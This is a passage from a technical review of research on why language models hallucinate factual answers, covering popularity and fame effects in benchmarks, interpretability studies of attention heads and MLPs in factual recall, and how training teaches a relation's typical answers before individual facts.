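Abdallah and colleagues had far more success with a correction that lowers the probability of popular options after the model has answered. It raised average accuracy from 43.8% to 75.8% in the version with the most popular wrong options, but always choosing the least popular option in that version would score 100% without any knowledge. With random wrong options, it raised accuracy by 7.2 points.

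### Famous people are easier to rule out

In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) found that fame can have the opposite effect. Each of the 2,925 questions in their test, ScientistQA, describes a scientist and names two similar candidates. The description fits both except for one fact, which rules out one of them. In their example, a physicist made major contributions to modern physics but did not formulate the theory of special relativity, and the model must choose between Albert Einstein and Enrico Fermi.

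GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 were each tested at two levels of reasoning, and error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2%. Each scientist was given a fame score based on the page views, length and external links of their Wikipedia page. The wrong candidate was the more famous one in 61.30% of the questions. If models simply preferred famous names, these questions should have produced more errors than the rest.

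In all eight settings, models made fewer errors when the wrong candidate was the more famous one. GPT-5.2 with more reasoning was wrong 8.20% of the time on these questions and 13.52% of the time on the others. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 with less reasoning, the figures were 17.40% and 34.19%. Questions with at least one candidate among the most famous 1% were also easier than the rest.

The design may explain this result. To rule out a candidate, a model has to know that the decisive fact doesn't fit, and it is more likely to know this about a famous person. Any preference for famous names would have the opposite effect, and the comparison measures only the net result. The models may therefore still have this preference, but it was too weak to outweigh what they knew.

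Hu and colleagues propose that the errors come from associations between particular people and particular awards, institutions or fields. When asked separately about the decisive fact for each of the two candidate scientists, the models answered both questions correctly in 36% to 80% of the cases they had got wrong, so many of the errors were not due to missing facts. Relation-prior fallback would require the model to know little about either scientist.

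### Rare medical concepts and invented codes

A third result concerns how often a concept appears in a body of text. In *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies*, Born, Kambhatla and colleagues (2026) gave hospital discharge notes to GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one experiment, they marked phrases in the notes and asked the models for the matching codes from SNOMED CT, a standard catalogue of medical concepts. Between 14% and 19% of the codes were what Born and colleagues call hallucinations, meaning that they did not exist in the current American edition.

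They estimated how common each concept is from 100,000 discharge notes and compared this with how often the models invented a code for it. The models invented codes slightly more often for rarer concepts. The correlation (−0.0386) is statistically significant, but frequency accounts for only about 0.15% of the variation. Some of the worst cases were abbreviations for routine blood tests, such as MCV and MCH. However, a concept that is common in discharge notes may have been rare in the models' training text, especially alongside its code.

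This correlation can't show whether wrong answers are common ones, because it uses the frequency of the *correct* concept, and a code that doesn't exist can't be a common answer. Born and colleagues' figures for Claude Opus 4.6 imply that 45% of its codes were correct, 14% did not exist and 41% were real codes for the wrong concept. Any tendency to replace rare conditions with common ones would appear in that 41%, which the correlation leaves out.

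### Common for the relation, famous, or frequent in text

These results can all be true because the studies relate mistakes to fame or to frequency in text, which both differ from answer frequency. If a model doesn't know who directed an obscure film, guessing by answer frequency would give the most prolific director, guessing by fame might give Steven Spielberg, and guessing by frequency in text might give Clint Eastwood, who is also written about as an actor.

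Fame and frequency in text tend to go together. Abdallah and colleagues measured the probability each model assigned to the answers' names without a question, and found an average correlation of 0.70 with Wikipedia page views. But these probabilities reflect how likely a name is in general, not as the answer to a particular kind of question. None of the three studies measured how common the wrong answers were for their relations.

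The form of the question also affects whether the fallback is visible. A model that answers freely can give the relation's most common value, make up a name or decline to answer, but a model given four options can only choose one of them. If the options for an obscure person's birthplace are four villages, a model that would have answered "London" has to pick a village, and the results don't show its fallback.

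A model that can answer a question without options may still fail to choose the right answer from a list. Google's Gemma-2-9B correctly answered 229 of the 874 questions mentioned above when it had no options. When the most popular wrong options were added, it chose the right answer for 33.5% of those 229 questions and 33.6% of the full set. Being able to produce the answer gave it no advantage in choosing it, so some of its multiple-choice mistakes were probably due more to the format than to missing knowledge or the popularity of the wrong options.

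## Which parts of a transformer favour a relation's typical answers?

Some researchers measure what a transformer's attention heads and MLPs add to the logits, because the model's answers alone don't reveal how it produced them. If fallback arises inside the network, some of these components should raise the logits of the same answers regardless of the subject.

### The three steps of recall

Most later studies start from the account in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023). They studied GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. For each model, they used about 1,200 unfinished sentences that it completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by", where the correct answer is "Apple".

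First, the early layers add information about the subject to the vector for "Music", the last token of its name. In these models, a token's vector can depend only on that token and the ones before it. The relation comes after "Music", so the early layers can't select the one fact that would complete the sentence, and they add many facts about the subject instead. Second, information about the relation moves to the last token of the sentence, where the model makes its prediction. Third, attention heads in later layers use the relation to extract the right attribute from the subject's vector.

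To test the first step, Geva and colleagues applied the network's final map to the subject's vector in the middle of the network and took the 50 highest-scoring words. For "Iron Man", these included "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark". They measured the share of these words that also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. This share rose through the layers to nearly 50%, compared with 4.1% for the average of the name's starting vectors in GPT-2 XL. Switching off ten consecutive early MLPs reduced the share by about 88%, while switching off attention reduced it by less than 30%. Most of the added information about the subject therefore came from the early MLPs.

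Geva and colleagues tested how information reaches the last token by blocking attention. In every head across a window of layers (nine in GPT-2 XL, five in GPT-J), they set the last token's attention scores for the subject to minus infinity. The softmax turns these scores into weights of exactly zero, so the last token could not read from the subject in those layers. Blocking the subject in the middle and upper layers reduced the probability of the correct answer by up to 60%. Blocking the words outside the subject's name reduced it by 35% to 45%, and this effect peaked in earlier layers, so the relation reaches the last token before the subject does.

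This test measures only how much probability the correct answer loses. A model that falls back when it can't access the subject would shift that probability to the relation's typical answers, but the measured loss would be the same if the probability went to unrelated words.

For the third step, they checked whether the output of an attention sublayer, taken alone, ranked the model's final answer first. It did so in at least one layer for 68.2% of the sentences. The answer ranked only about 1,000th in the subject's own vector, so the heads were selecting it and not just copying the top word. (A simple linear map can imitate this step better for some relations than for others, a difference that Lu and colleagues connect to made-up answers.)

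When the last token could not read from the subject, the share of sentences in which attention ranked the answer first fell from 68.2% to 30.2%. In the remaining cases, some information about the subject may have arrived through other tokens, as Geva and colleagues acknowledge. The relation words may also have been enough to favour the answer by themselves.

### Subject heads and relation heads

In the three-step account, the relation mainly helps to select a fact about the subject. Chughtai and colleagues found that the relation words also directly raise the scores of answers. They mainly studied Pythia-2.8B, an open model from 2023, using 106 hand-written prompts, such as "Fact: Tom Brady plays the sport of", which covered ten relations.

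Their method, direct logit attribution, multiplies a head's output by the network's final map to show how much the head adds to each answer's logit. They also split this amount by the token it came from, which is possible because a head's output is a weighted sum over tokens. Leaving out the rescaling step, the contribution of head $h$ to answer $a$ is

$$c_h(a) = \sum_j \alpha_{h,j}\,(W_h x_j)\cdot u_a$$

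Here $x_j$ is the vector for token $j$, $\alpha_{h,j}$ is the attention weight on that token, $W_h$ is the head's matrix, and $u_a$ is the part of the final map that belongs to answer $a$. Summing the terms for the subject's tokens gives the subject's share of the contribution, and summing those for the relation's tokens gives the relation's share.

For each relation, Chughtai and colleagues averaged these two shares of the correct answer's logit over all prompts. They called a head a subject head if the subject's share was more than ten times the relation's, and a relation head if the relation's share was more than ten times the subject's. They called the rest mixed heads, and they concede that the cut-off is somewhat arbitrary.

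Relation heads raise the scores of many sports for any player, or many countries for any landmark. Subject heads raise the same attributes of a subject whatever the question is. For example, one raises the score of "basketball" for Michael Jordan even when the prompt asks for his country.

Mixed heads use both the subject and the relation. In one of them, head 15 in layer 22, the relation words in the prompt about Michael Jordan's sport added 1.08 to the score for "games" and 1.03 to the score for "basketball". His name added another 0.40 to the score for "basketball". In total, "basketball" got 1.43 and "games" got 1.35.

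Across all prompts, relation heads supplied 24% of the correct answer's logit, subject heads 18%, mixed heads 27% and MLPs 30%. These figures measure the logit relative to the average logit over the vocabulary and leave out several parts of the model that lowered it. Chughtai and colleagues also removed each group's direct contribution to the logits and measured how much the loss rose. These are their results for five of the relations.

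| Prompt | Normal loss | Without subject heads | Without relation heads | Without mixed heads | Without MLPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "plays the sport of" | 0.68 | +17% | +254% | +346% | +483% |
| "is in the country of" | 0.51 | +250% | +710% | +375% | +207% |
| "has the capital city of" | 1.41 | +67% | +206% | +91% | +223% |
| "is a professor at the university of" | 0.62 | +128% | +503% | +79% | +714% |
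| "has the primary macronutrient of" | 1.60 | +191% | +11% | +69% | +189% |

The relation heads matter a great deal for countries but hardly at all for macronutrients. Part of this effect may come from helping the model give the right type of answer, since the loss also rises if the model starts to predict words that aren't countries. The table therefore can't show how strongly the heads favour one country over another.

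### Does the subject affect relation heads?

A head that reads mostly from the relation words could still depend on the subject, because earlier layers may have copied information about the subject into those words. To test this, Chughtai and colleagues took the outputs of the five most important relation heads from a prompt about one subject and inserted them into a prompt about another subject with the same relation. If those outputs depended on the subject, the swap should have made the model do worse.

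For sports, it did no worse on average. For countries, the probability of the correct answer also did not fall on average, but its lead over the other subject's answer shrank slightly. Relation heads in Pythia-2.8B therefore seem to make little use of the subject, at least for these relations.

The result did not carry over fully to Pythia-6.9B. One head in that model attended only to the relation words but raised the score of "basketball" for Michael Jordan and "soccer" for David Beckham. Chughtai and colleagues suspected that the network had already copied each player's sport into its representation of the word "sport". When they blocked attention from the relation words to the player's name, the head raised the same set of sports for every player. So in larger models, a head can look like a relation head and still help recall facts about the subject.

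### Common words and rare countries

Relation heads could produce a typical answer only if they raised some answers more than others. Chughtai and colleagues found that they do so for each relation, and that the pattern barely changes with the subject. In the prompt about Michael Jordan, the most important relation head ranked "soccer", "tennis", "football" and "cricket" above "basketball".

These preferences don't clearly follow how often each value is the relation's correct answer. On a prompt for England's capital, the top relation head gave high scores to London, Paris and Delhi, but also to New York and Mumbai, which are not national capitals. The preferences more likely reflect how often the names appear in text. Chughtai and colleagues say that heads with several functions generally raise common attributes more than less common ones, but they don't publish a measurement of this.

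Like the heads, the MLPs at the last token raise the scores of many answers of the right type for any subject, but the answers they raise most are often obscure. For the country of the Eiffel Tower, their top words included Niger, Zimbabwe and the first part of "Burkina Faso", and for sports they included squash, skiing and surfing. The model's answer depends on the sum of all these contributions, so the MLPs' boost to rare answers may partly offset the heads' boost to common ones. Chughtai and colleagues did not compare that sum with the relation prior.

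*Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) reports that most heads in the last layer favour frequent words such as "and" and "a". This lowers the probability of the correct answer and so makes the model less confident, but it isn't relation-prior fallback, because these words are not typical answers for relations such as birthplace or profession.

### What happens when the subject adds less

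In an invented example, a model has to name the sport of a Hungarian fencer. The relation heads and MLPs favour "football", while the parts that respond to the subject raise the scores of both "fencing" and "Hungary".

| Answer | From the relation | From the subject | Total logit | Probability | With half the subject's part | With none of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Football | 4.0 | 0.0 | 4.0 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.68 |
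| Tennis | 3.0 | 0.0 | 3.0 | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Fencing | 1.5 | 3.5 | 5.0 | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| Hungary | 0.0 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

The relation alone would give "football", and the subject alone isn't enough to choose between "fencing" and "Hungary". Added together, they give the correct answer, "fencing".

Now suppose the model has learned less about the fencer, so that everything the subject contributes is multiplied by the same factor $k < 1$. "Fencing" stays ahead only while $1.5 + 3.5k > 4$, or $k > 0.71$, so at $k = 0.5$ the model answers "football".

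This last step is an inference from studies of subjects the models knew. It assumes that an unfamiliar name adds little, but such a name could also mislead the model. A Brazilian-looking surname, for example, might by itself make "football" more likely, and the answer would then be a name-cue guess.

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) tested part of the inference by asking Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A subject counted as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right and as unknown if it got them all wrong. The heads that normally extract attributes gave less weight to the names of unknown subjects. In the formula above, $\alpha_{h,j}$ is therefore smaller for the subject's tokens, which shrinks the subject's contribution if everything else stays the same.

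They also found a cause by using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's vectors into simpler features. One feature is active mainly for unknown names, and another mainly for known ones. When they added the "unknown" feature to the vector of a familiar name, the heads attended less to that name. Adding the "known" feature had the opposite effect. Adding similar features in Llama 3.1 8B changed its attention in the same way.

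These experiments support the claim that the subject term shrinks, but Ferrando and colleagues did not measure whether the model then gave the relation's most common answer.

### Two kinds of error

If fallback comes from a weak subject term, wrong answers should often follow a failure of the first step of recall. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2024) looked for such failures in Llama 2 7B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J in *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations*. They started with roughly 80,000 questions, kept those for which the model's likely next words included a capitalised one, and collected between 24,000 and 31,000 wrong answers per model.

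For each error, they examined what the MLPs had added at the last token of the subject's name. If the correct answer ranked in the top 1% of the vocabulary in at least one layer, they concluded that the model had retrieved the fact but failed to select it, and called this an extraction error. Otherwise, they classified the error as an enrichment error, meaning the early MLPs had supplied too little information about the subject.

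| | Llama 2 7B | Pythia-6.9B | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly | 49.7% | 24.8% | 26.6% |
| Enrichment errors (share of all errors) | 22.1% | 30.2% | 67.3% |
| Extraction errors (share of all errors) | 77.9% | 69.8% | 32.7% |

By this measure, most of the errors in Llama 2 and Pythia did not come from missing knowledge of the subject. But the test for retrieval is lenient. If an answer's rank were random and independent in each of 32 layers, it would reach the top 1% at least once in about 28% of cases. Real layers are not independent, so that figure is only a rough guide, but some of the "extraction" errors probably involve facts that the model never retrieved. In Llama 2, the top 1% is also about 320 words, enough to include many countries unrelated to the subject.

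Yu and colleagues then checked the division by adding noise to the subject's name until the model preferred the correct answer to its original wrong one, and swapping individual MLP and attention outputs between the noisy and original runs. Early MLPs mattered most for enrichment errors, and late attention for extraction errors.

Some features of enrichment errors are consistent with fallback. Their subjects tended to be relatively unknown, and 86% of the noise samples failed to make the model prefer the correct answer, compared with 45% for extraction errors. Changing the subject's vector would not alter an answer that doesn't depend on the subject. But the wrong answer would also persist if the model had no information that favoured the correct one, so this result doesn't establish fallback.

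Other features of enrichment errors fit fallback less well. Yu and colleagues describe the wrong answers as often nonsensical, whereas fallback should produce sensible answers of the right type. They also write that the model is less certain when it makes these errors, but the average entropy they report is slightly lower for enrichment errors (4.54) than for extraction errors (4.76), which suggests the opposite. They did not count how many of the wrong answers were the relation's most common ones.

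### Newer models and scattered facts

The roles of MLPs and attention may differ between models. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, compared 17 models using causal tracing. This method adds noise to the subject's name, then restores the original output of one part of the network to measure how much of the correct answer's probability returns. In GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.2 1B, restoring the early MLPs helped most, as the standard account predicts. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, restoring early attention had the larger effect.

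A DeepSeek model behaved like Qwen, but it is a retrained Qwen model, so it adds little independent evidence. Choe and colleagues' first two tests gave conflicting results. Restoring the early attention sublayers in the Qwen models pointed to early attention, but cutting them off hardly changed the effect. A third test, which set the outputs of attention or MLPs to zero, again pointed to early attention. A weak subject term in Qwen may therefore come from something other than the weak early MLPs that Yu and colleagues describe.

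Some relations are also easier to identify from the heads than others. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (Popovič and Färber, 2026) trained simple linear classifiers to identify the relation from the heads' contributions just before the model named the answer, using three Llama 3 models and one Qwen3 model with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The classifiers chose correctly among five relations about 90% of the time. Their accuracy was about 65% when the input included only what the heads had taken from the last token of the subject's name. Much of the information about the relation therefore comes from the other words, as one would expect if relation heads exist in these models too.

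The classifier had to choose among 16 relations, and its results varied widely between them. For Llama 3.1 8B, its F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, was 99% for the constellation an object belongs to but only 40% for "part of". Precision was lower for relations with many possible answers in Wikidata and higher when fewer heads supplied 95% of the classifier's evidence. Popovič and Färber conclude that a relation's range of answers predicts how concentrated its signal is.

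If so, a few heads might be enough to supply the typical answers for a relation with a narrow range. But as Popovič and Färber point out, the concentration in a few heads is a property of the trained classifier, and the network itself may use other heads. Their evidence is also correlational, and it concerns which relation the heads signal, not which answers they make more likely.

Information about the subject seems to be much more scattered. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) studied Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, using 2,000 prompts that each model answered correctly. For a prompt about Angela Merkel's mother tongue, for example, they first froze the vectors for her name at one layer and copied them into all the later layers, to find the earliest layer at which the model still answered "German". On average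 across prompts, this was around layer 5 of 32 in Llama and layer 8 of 36 in Qwen.

They then tested which of the earlier layers were necessary by replacing the vectors in some layers with those from the same prompt about Bill Gates, whose mother tongue is English. If the model still answered "German", those layers weren't necessary. The shortest routes they found skipped at least one layer in 33.1% of Llama's cases and 78.6% of Qwen's. When they continued the search into later layers, they found a second route to the same answer in 80.1% of Llama's cases and 82.7% of Qwen's.

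Weak information in one layer therefore does not necessarily limit the model to the relation's most common answers, since later layers may still supply the fact. However, Hochman and colleagues caution that a model may never use these second routes unless someone interferes with it. They found the routes for facts that the models knew. Their experiment did not cover facts that appeared only a few times in training, which may have fewer routes or none.

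### The trouble with studying correct answers

Geva et al., Choe et al. and Hochman et al. all selected prompts that the model answered correctly. Chughtai et al. required the correct answer to be among the model's ten most likely words, and it usually ranked first. This selection makes sense for studying recall, because researchers can't observe a model retrieving a fact it doesn't have. But it excludes most of the cases in which fallback would do harm.

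The selection can also mix recall with lucky guesses. If a relation's typical answer happens to be correct for some subject, the prompt passes the filter even though the subject may have contributed almost nothing. Saynova and colleagues traced how information moves through the network and found that models use distinct mechanisms for recalled facts, shortcuts and guesses. The 60% drop after blocking the subject is an average over all the correct answers, so it could combine a much larger drop for recalled facts with a small one for guesses.

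## In what order does training teach typical answers and individual facts?

Early in training, a model doesn't yet know any subject, so researchers can observe how it answers without that knowledge. In two sets of experiments, small models learned typical answers before individual facts.

### A task simple enough for a proof

Nichani and colleagues designed a task that reduces a factual question to a subject, a relation and an answer. The task has $S$ subjects and $R$ relations, each a single token, and every subject-relation pair has one correct answer. Each relation has its own set of at most $D$ possible answers, and these sets don't overlap. A prompt contains one subject and one relation at random positions among noise tokens. To predict the answer, the model must learn to pick out the subject and relation, and it must memorize the answer for each pair.

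Their model is a single attention head without the softmax. Its score for answer $a$ is

$$\text{logit}(a) = \sum_{t} w(z_t)\, v(a, z_t)$$

where $z_t$ is the token at position $t$, $w(z)$ is the attention weight of token $z$, and $v(a, z)$ is the support that this token lends to answer $a$. All these parameters start close to zero.

Nichani and colleagues prove that training eventually brings the loss to zero, at which point the model knows every fact. Their Theorem 6 concerns what happens on the way. It assumes that every pair of subject and relation appears equally often, that subjects far outnumber relations, and that there are enough different noise tokens. If the starting values are small enough, there is then a moment in training when

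$$\sum_a \left(p(a \mid r) - \hat{p}(a \mid \text{prompt})\right)^2 \le \varepsilon^2$$

for every prompt that contains relation $r$. Here $\hat{p}$ is the model's probability, and $\varepsilon$ can be as small as one likes. At that moment the model outputs the relation prior, whatever the subject. The parameters for subjects and noise tokens have stayed close to zero.

The proof doesn't require a relation's answers to be equally common, so it also covers relations like the earlier example, in which 40% of people are politicians.

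### Why the relation comes first

The score multiplies $w(z)$ by $v(a, z)$, so each grows at a speed proportional to the other. Early growth is therefore exponential, at a rate that depends on how often the token appears. Each relation appears in $1/R$ of the prompts, and each subject in only $1/S$.

The rate also depends on how much the token narrows down the answer. At the start, the model spreads its probability evenly over all answers. Let $d_r$ be the distance between this even spread and the relation prior (the square root of the summed squared differences). The relation's parameters then grow at a rate of about $d_r/R$, and a subject's parameters at a rate of no more than $2/S$. Since $d_r$ is at least $1/\sqrt{2D}$, the theorem's condition

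$$S \ge 8R\sqrt{2D}$$

keeps every subject's growth rate to at most a quarter of any relation's.

If two parameters grow exponentially from 0.00001, one at four times the rate of the other, the slower one has reached only about 0.00018 when the faster one reaches 1. Once the relation's parameters have reduced the loss as far as they can, the remaining errors depend on the subject, and only the subject's parameters can reduce the loss further.

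Nichani and colleagues ran this model with 16 subjects, 4 relations and 8 answers per relation, 32 in all. The loss started at $\ln 32$, or 3.47 nats, which corresponds to treating all 32 answers as equally likely. It then fell to $\ln 8$, or 2.08 nats, and stayed there for a while. At this stage the model had ruled out the 24 answers that belonged to other relations but still treated the remaining eight as equally likely. Finally, the loss fell to zero.

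The theorem's condition would require at least 128 subjects here, so the stages can appear well outside the range the proof covers. The condition is cautious, since even with 16 subjects and eight equally common answers, the early growth rate is much higher for a relation (about 0.077) than for a subject (about 0.029). Nichani and colleagues warn, however, that the middle stage can look different when subjects don't greatly outnumber relations.

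A similar stage appeared in a model with ordinary softmax attention and random token vectors. The total probability of all answers of the right type approached 1 while the overall loss was still high. This shows that the model had learned from the relation which type of answer to give, but not that the probabilities within that type matched the relation prior.

### Invented biographies

Zucchet and colleagues found the same order in a setting closer to real language. They trained a 44-million-parameter transformer on biographies of invented people, 64,000 by default. Each person has a unique name and six attributes, which each biography states in six sentences in random order. The sentences come from 25 templates per attribute. For every person, they kept five of the 25 only for testing, so the model couldn't succeed by repeating a memorised sentence. The name and the kind of attribute always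 come before the value, so predicting the value tests recall.

All values of an attribute are equally likely, so the no-knowledge baseline is again the logarithm of their number, averaged over the six attributes.

| Attribute | Possible values | Loss without knowledge (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Birth date | 200 years × 12 months × 31 days | 11.22 |
| Birthplace | 800 | 6.68 |
| Current location | 800 | 6.68 |
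| Company | 500 | 6.21 |
| University | 200 | 5.30 |
| Major | 100 | 4.61 |
| Average | | 6.78 |

A model that relied perfectly on the relation prior would give each of the 800 cities the same probability, and greedy decoding would pick one more or less arbitrarily. The experiment can therefore show whether a model learns the prior, but not whether it prefers common answers to rare ones.

Training went through three phases. In a very short first phase, the model learned the overall distribution of values, and its loss fell to the baseline. The loss then stayed there, with almost no correct answers, during what Zucchet and colleagues call a plateau. The model began to connect people with their attributes only after the plateau. A model that knew about some individuals could have the same loss if overconfident errors cancelled out its gains, but it is hard to see why they would cancel so exactly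 for so long.

The phases appeared in models with up to 400 million parameters, with different learning rates and batch sizes, and in a recurrent network without attention. The length of the plateau depended mainly on the number of people. Zucchet and colleagues varied this number from 4,000 to 256,000, and the plateau grew almost in proportion. This supports a statistical explanation, in which the model has to train on several biographies of the same person before it can detect that the values belong to that person, and each person comes up less often when there are more people. In the default setting, the training run contains about 32 biographies per person.

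### Why individual facts have to wait

The plateau also occurs because the parameters that process a person's name learn slowly. Training corrects a network by sending each prediction error back through the connections that produced the prediction. If the model places little attention on the name when it predicts a birthplace, little of the error reaches those parameters.

Zucchet and colleagues tested this explanation by transplanting attention patterns. They trained a reference model and saved copies at several points. They then trained a new model from the same starting parameters, but replaced its attention weights throughout training with those from one saved copy. If attention is the bottleneck, a new model with mature attention patterns should learn the facts sooner.

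Attention patterns from later in the plateau helped the new model more than earlier ones, and with patterns from after the plateau, the new model had no plateau. Because this experiment changed the attention weights directly, it is stronger evidence than a correlation between attention and learning would be.

The exception was attention patterns saved after 500 or 1,000 steps, which were considerably worse than those of an untrained model. At that point, the reference model attended mainly to the words that indicate the kind of attribute, which were all it needed to predict the overall distribution of values. Learning the typical answers first therefore seems to delay learning about individuals. During the plateau, attention gradually moved back to the names.

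Wang, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models*, offer a reason for this shift. In their analysis of a one-layer transformer, a token gets less attention if it occurs with many different answers. "Was born in", which occurs with hundreds of cities, therefore gets less attention than a full name, which occurs with just one. In the one-layer models they trained, the correlation between the variety of a token's answers and its attention was below −0.8. They also observed plateaus in Pythia-160M, which they trained on biographies of 100,000 invented people.

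Their experiments also show that varied wording matters. When trained on five differently worded biographies per person, Pythia-160M predicted the first token of the right answer 94.7% of the time in new wordings. With one biography per person, it did so only 15.4% of the time, although it scored 95.8% on the biographies it had seen. It had memorised the text but usually couldn't use it in a differently worded sentence. Some of the 15.4% may be typical answers that happened to be right, since many of the universities' names begin with "University". The same may happen with an obscure person whom real training text mentions only once, so a model could give a typical answer even though its training data contained the fact.

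### People the model has never seen

Zucchet and colleagues tested a model on 16,000 people who did not appear in its training data. The model did not return to the relation prior for these unknown names, even if learning started from that prior. Shortly after the plateau, as the model began to learn about the people in its training data, its loss on the unseen people rose above the no-knowledge baseline.

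The names in this dataset contain no information about the attributes, so any prediction other than the relation prior raises the expected loss. For example, a model that puts half its probability on one of the 800 cities and spreads the rest evenly has an expected loss of 7.37 nats, compared with 6.68 for the prior. A loss above the baseline therefore means the model was too confident in particular answers.

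The model was still less confident about unseen people than about known ones. On average, its most likely token had a lower probability, and its probabilities were more spread out. Some signal that the person was unfamiliar must therefore have reached the output, but it was too weak to make the model return to the relation prior.

The higher loss doesn't show whether the answers depended on the name. The model could have given every unseen person the same few cities, or a different city for each name. Shared first names make the second possibility more plausible. Zucchet and colleagues used 900 first names for 64,000 people, so about 70 known people share each first name, and the model may have reused what it had stored about some of them. They don't establish which known people influence these answers.

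Shared names may also explain why this result differs from what the simpler model would do. In Nichani and colleagues' task, every subject is a separate token. If a subject never appears in training, its parameters keep their starting values, which favour no answer, so the prediction depends only on the rest of the prompt. This follows from their equations, though later training might still have moved the relation's parameters away from the true shares. Real names are made of pieces that also occur in other names, so the biographies are a better guide to real models in this respect.

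But the 800 cities in the biographies are equally likely, so the model has no strongly favoured answer to return to, which may matter just as much. If 40% of the people had been born in the same city, the relation's contribution to that city's logit might have outweighed whatever an unfamiliar name added. The experiment rules out an automatic return to the prior, but it doesn't show how a model would behave when one answer is far more common than the others.

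### Famous and obscure people

In most of these experiments, every person appears equally often in the training data, whereas in real training text a few people appear very often and most appear rarely. Zucchet and colleagues varied how often each person appears by making the probability of the $i$-th person proportional to $i^{-\alpha}$. At $\alpha = 0$ everyone is equally common, and at $\alpha = 1$ the frequencies follow Zipf's law, which roughly describes word frequencies in ordinary text.

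Moderate inequality in how often people appeared in the training data shortened the plateau, especially for $\alpha$ between 0.6 and 0.8. The most common people appear often enough for the model to develop the right attention patterns, which it can then use for everyone else. But facts about the rarest people take longer to learn. Famous subjects may therefore move a large model trained on real text out of the relation-only stage early, before it has learned anything about most obscure ones.

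In one condition, which comes closer to the obscure subjects in real questions, 8,000 of the 128,000 people were "celebrities" who appeared eight times as often as the rest. After 16,000 training steps, the model had seen about 89 biographies of each celebrity and 11 of everybody else, assuming the default batch size. It confidently gave the right answers about the celebrities but was right only about 50% of the time about the others.

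The 50% accuracy on non-celebrities is far higher than falling back could achieve, since a blind guess is right only 1% of the time even for majors, the attribute with the fewest values. The network can also store more than this. In another experiment with 128,000 people and 16,000 steps, Zucchet and colleagues trained a model on a small group first and then on everybody equally, and it reached 94.9%. Further training on the non-celebrities alone also raised their accuracy from 50% to nearly 70%.

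An accuracy of 50% doesn't show what the model answers in the other half of the cases. It might spread its probability evenly over the possible values, as in the plateau, or give a confident wrong answer, as for unseen people. Errors about rare people also have a different cause here than during the plateau, when the model lacks the attention patterns needed to recall facts about anyone. In this condition, those patterns work well for the celebrities, but the model has only partly learned the facts about everyone else.

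Both toy settings show that a transformer *can* learn the relation prior before individual facts, and why. We can't infer from them how often a large trained model gives typical answers about obscure subjects, because such a model is at different stages of learning for different subjects. Some subjects appear thousands of times in its training text, and others appear once or never.

### Checkpoints of larger models

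Several groups have looked for a similar order in larger models by testing checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. Many used OLMo, a family of models whose developers publish the checkpoints and the training data.

An early study, *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024), added new facts to the training of OLMo models. According to Zucchet and colleagues' summary, each encounter with a fact raised its probability a little, and the gain gradually faded if the fact didn't come up again.

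*LMEnt* (2025) counts the facts that a model gained and lost in each interval of 20,000 training steps. The model learned some facts in the first interval and kept gaining and losing facts throughout training, with the largest share of gains in the last interval. The pattern differed between relations such as country and religion. Because a model can later get a fact wrong that it once got right, *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) measures recall as a function of how often a model has encountered a fact, instead of looking for when the model learned it.

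In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025), OLMo was more likely to recall facts that appeared more often in its training text, and it already recalled high-frequency facts well at early checkpoints. In *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026), models that received further training on documents about particular entities learned little about the rarely mentioned ones and never learned some of them at all.

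That study also shows why a falling loss is a poor guide to factual knowledge. Over 100 passes through the same documents, the loss of a one-billion-parameter Llama model fell and then levelled off, but its recall of facts peaked after three to five passes and then collapsed. Zucchet and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring the loss only on the attribute values.

If each fact in a large model went through its own relation-only stage, these studies could easily miss it. The stages would come at different times for different subjects, so average accuracy would rise smoothly, without a visible plateau. The studies also measure only how often the model is right, so they can't show a change from typical wrong answers to invented ones.

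Evidence from inside OLMo-7B about this order is at most suggestive. *Time Course MechInterp* (2025) reports that general attention heads dominate early training and provide the basis for later specialisation. It also reports that the model learned relations whose answers are locations faster than those whose answers are names. The general heads may include relation heads, which raise the logits of typical answers, but a head can be general in other ways, so the early dominance of general heads doesn't establish that relation heads form first.

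The clearest stages in real models come from a different task, comparing two entities. In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked models questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. At each checkpoint, they used a regression to test whether the model's choices were best predicted by how often the training text had mentioned each name so far, the order of the names in the question, or the true values.

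They tested nine comparisons in both directions, for 18 versions of the task. At the earliest public checkpoint of OLMo-2 32B, after 9 billion tokens, the number of mentions mattered most in 15 of the 18. These included eight of the nine versions that asked for the smaller value. Choosing the better-known name is usually wrong in those versions, so the early preference is unlikely to reflect partial knowledge of the answers. At later checkpoints, the order of the names tended to matter most, and then the true values did. For the areas of countries, the 32B model reached this last stage after about 400 billion tokens and the 13B model after about a trillion. The 1B and 7B models never reached it.

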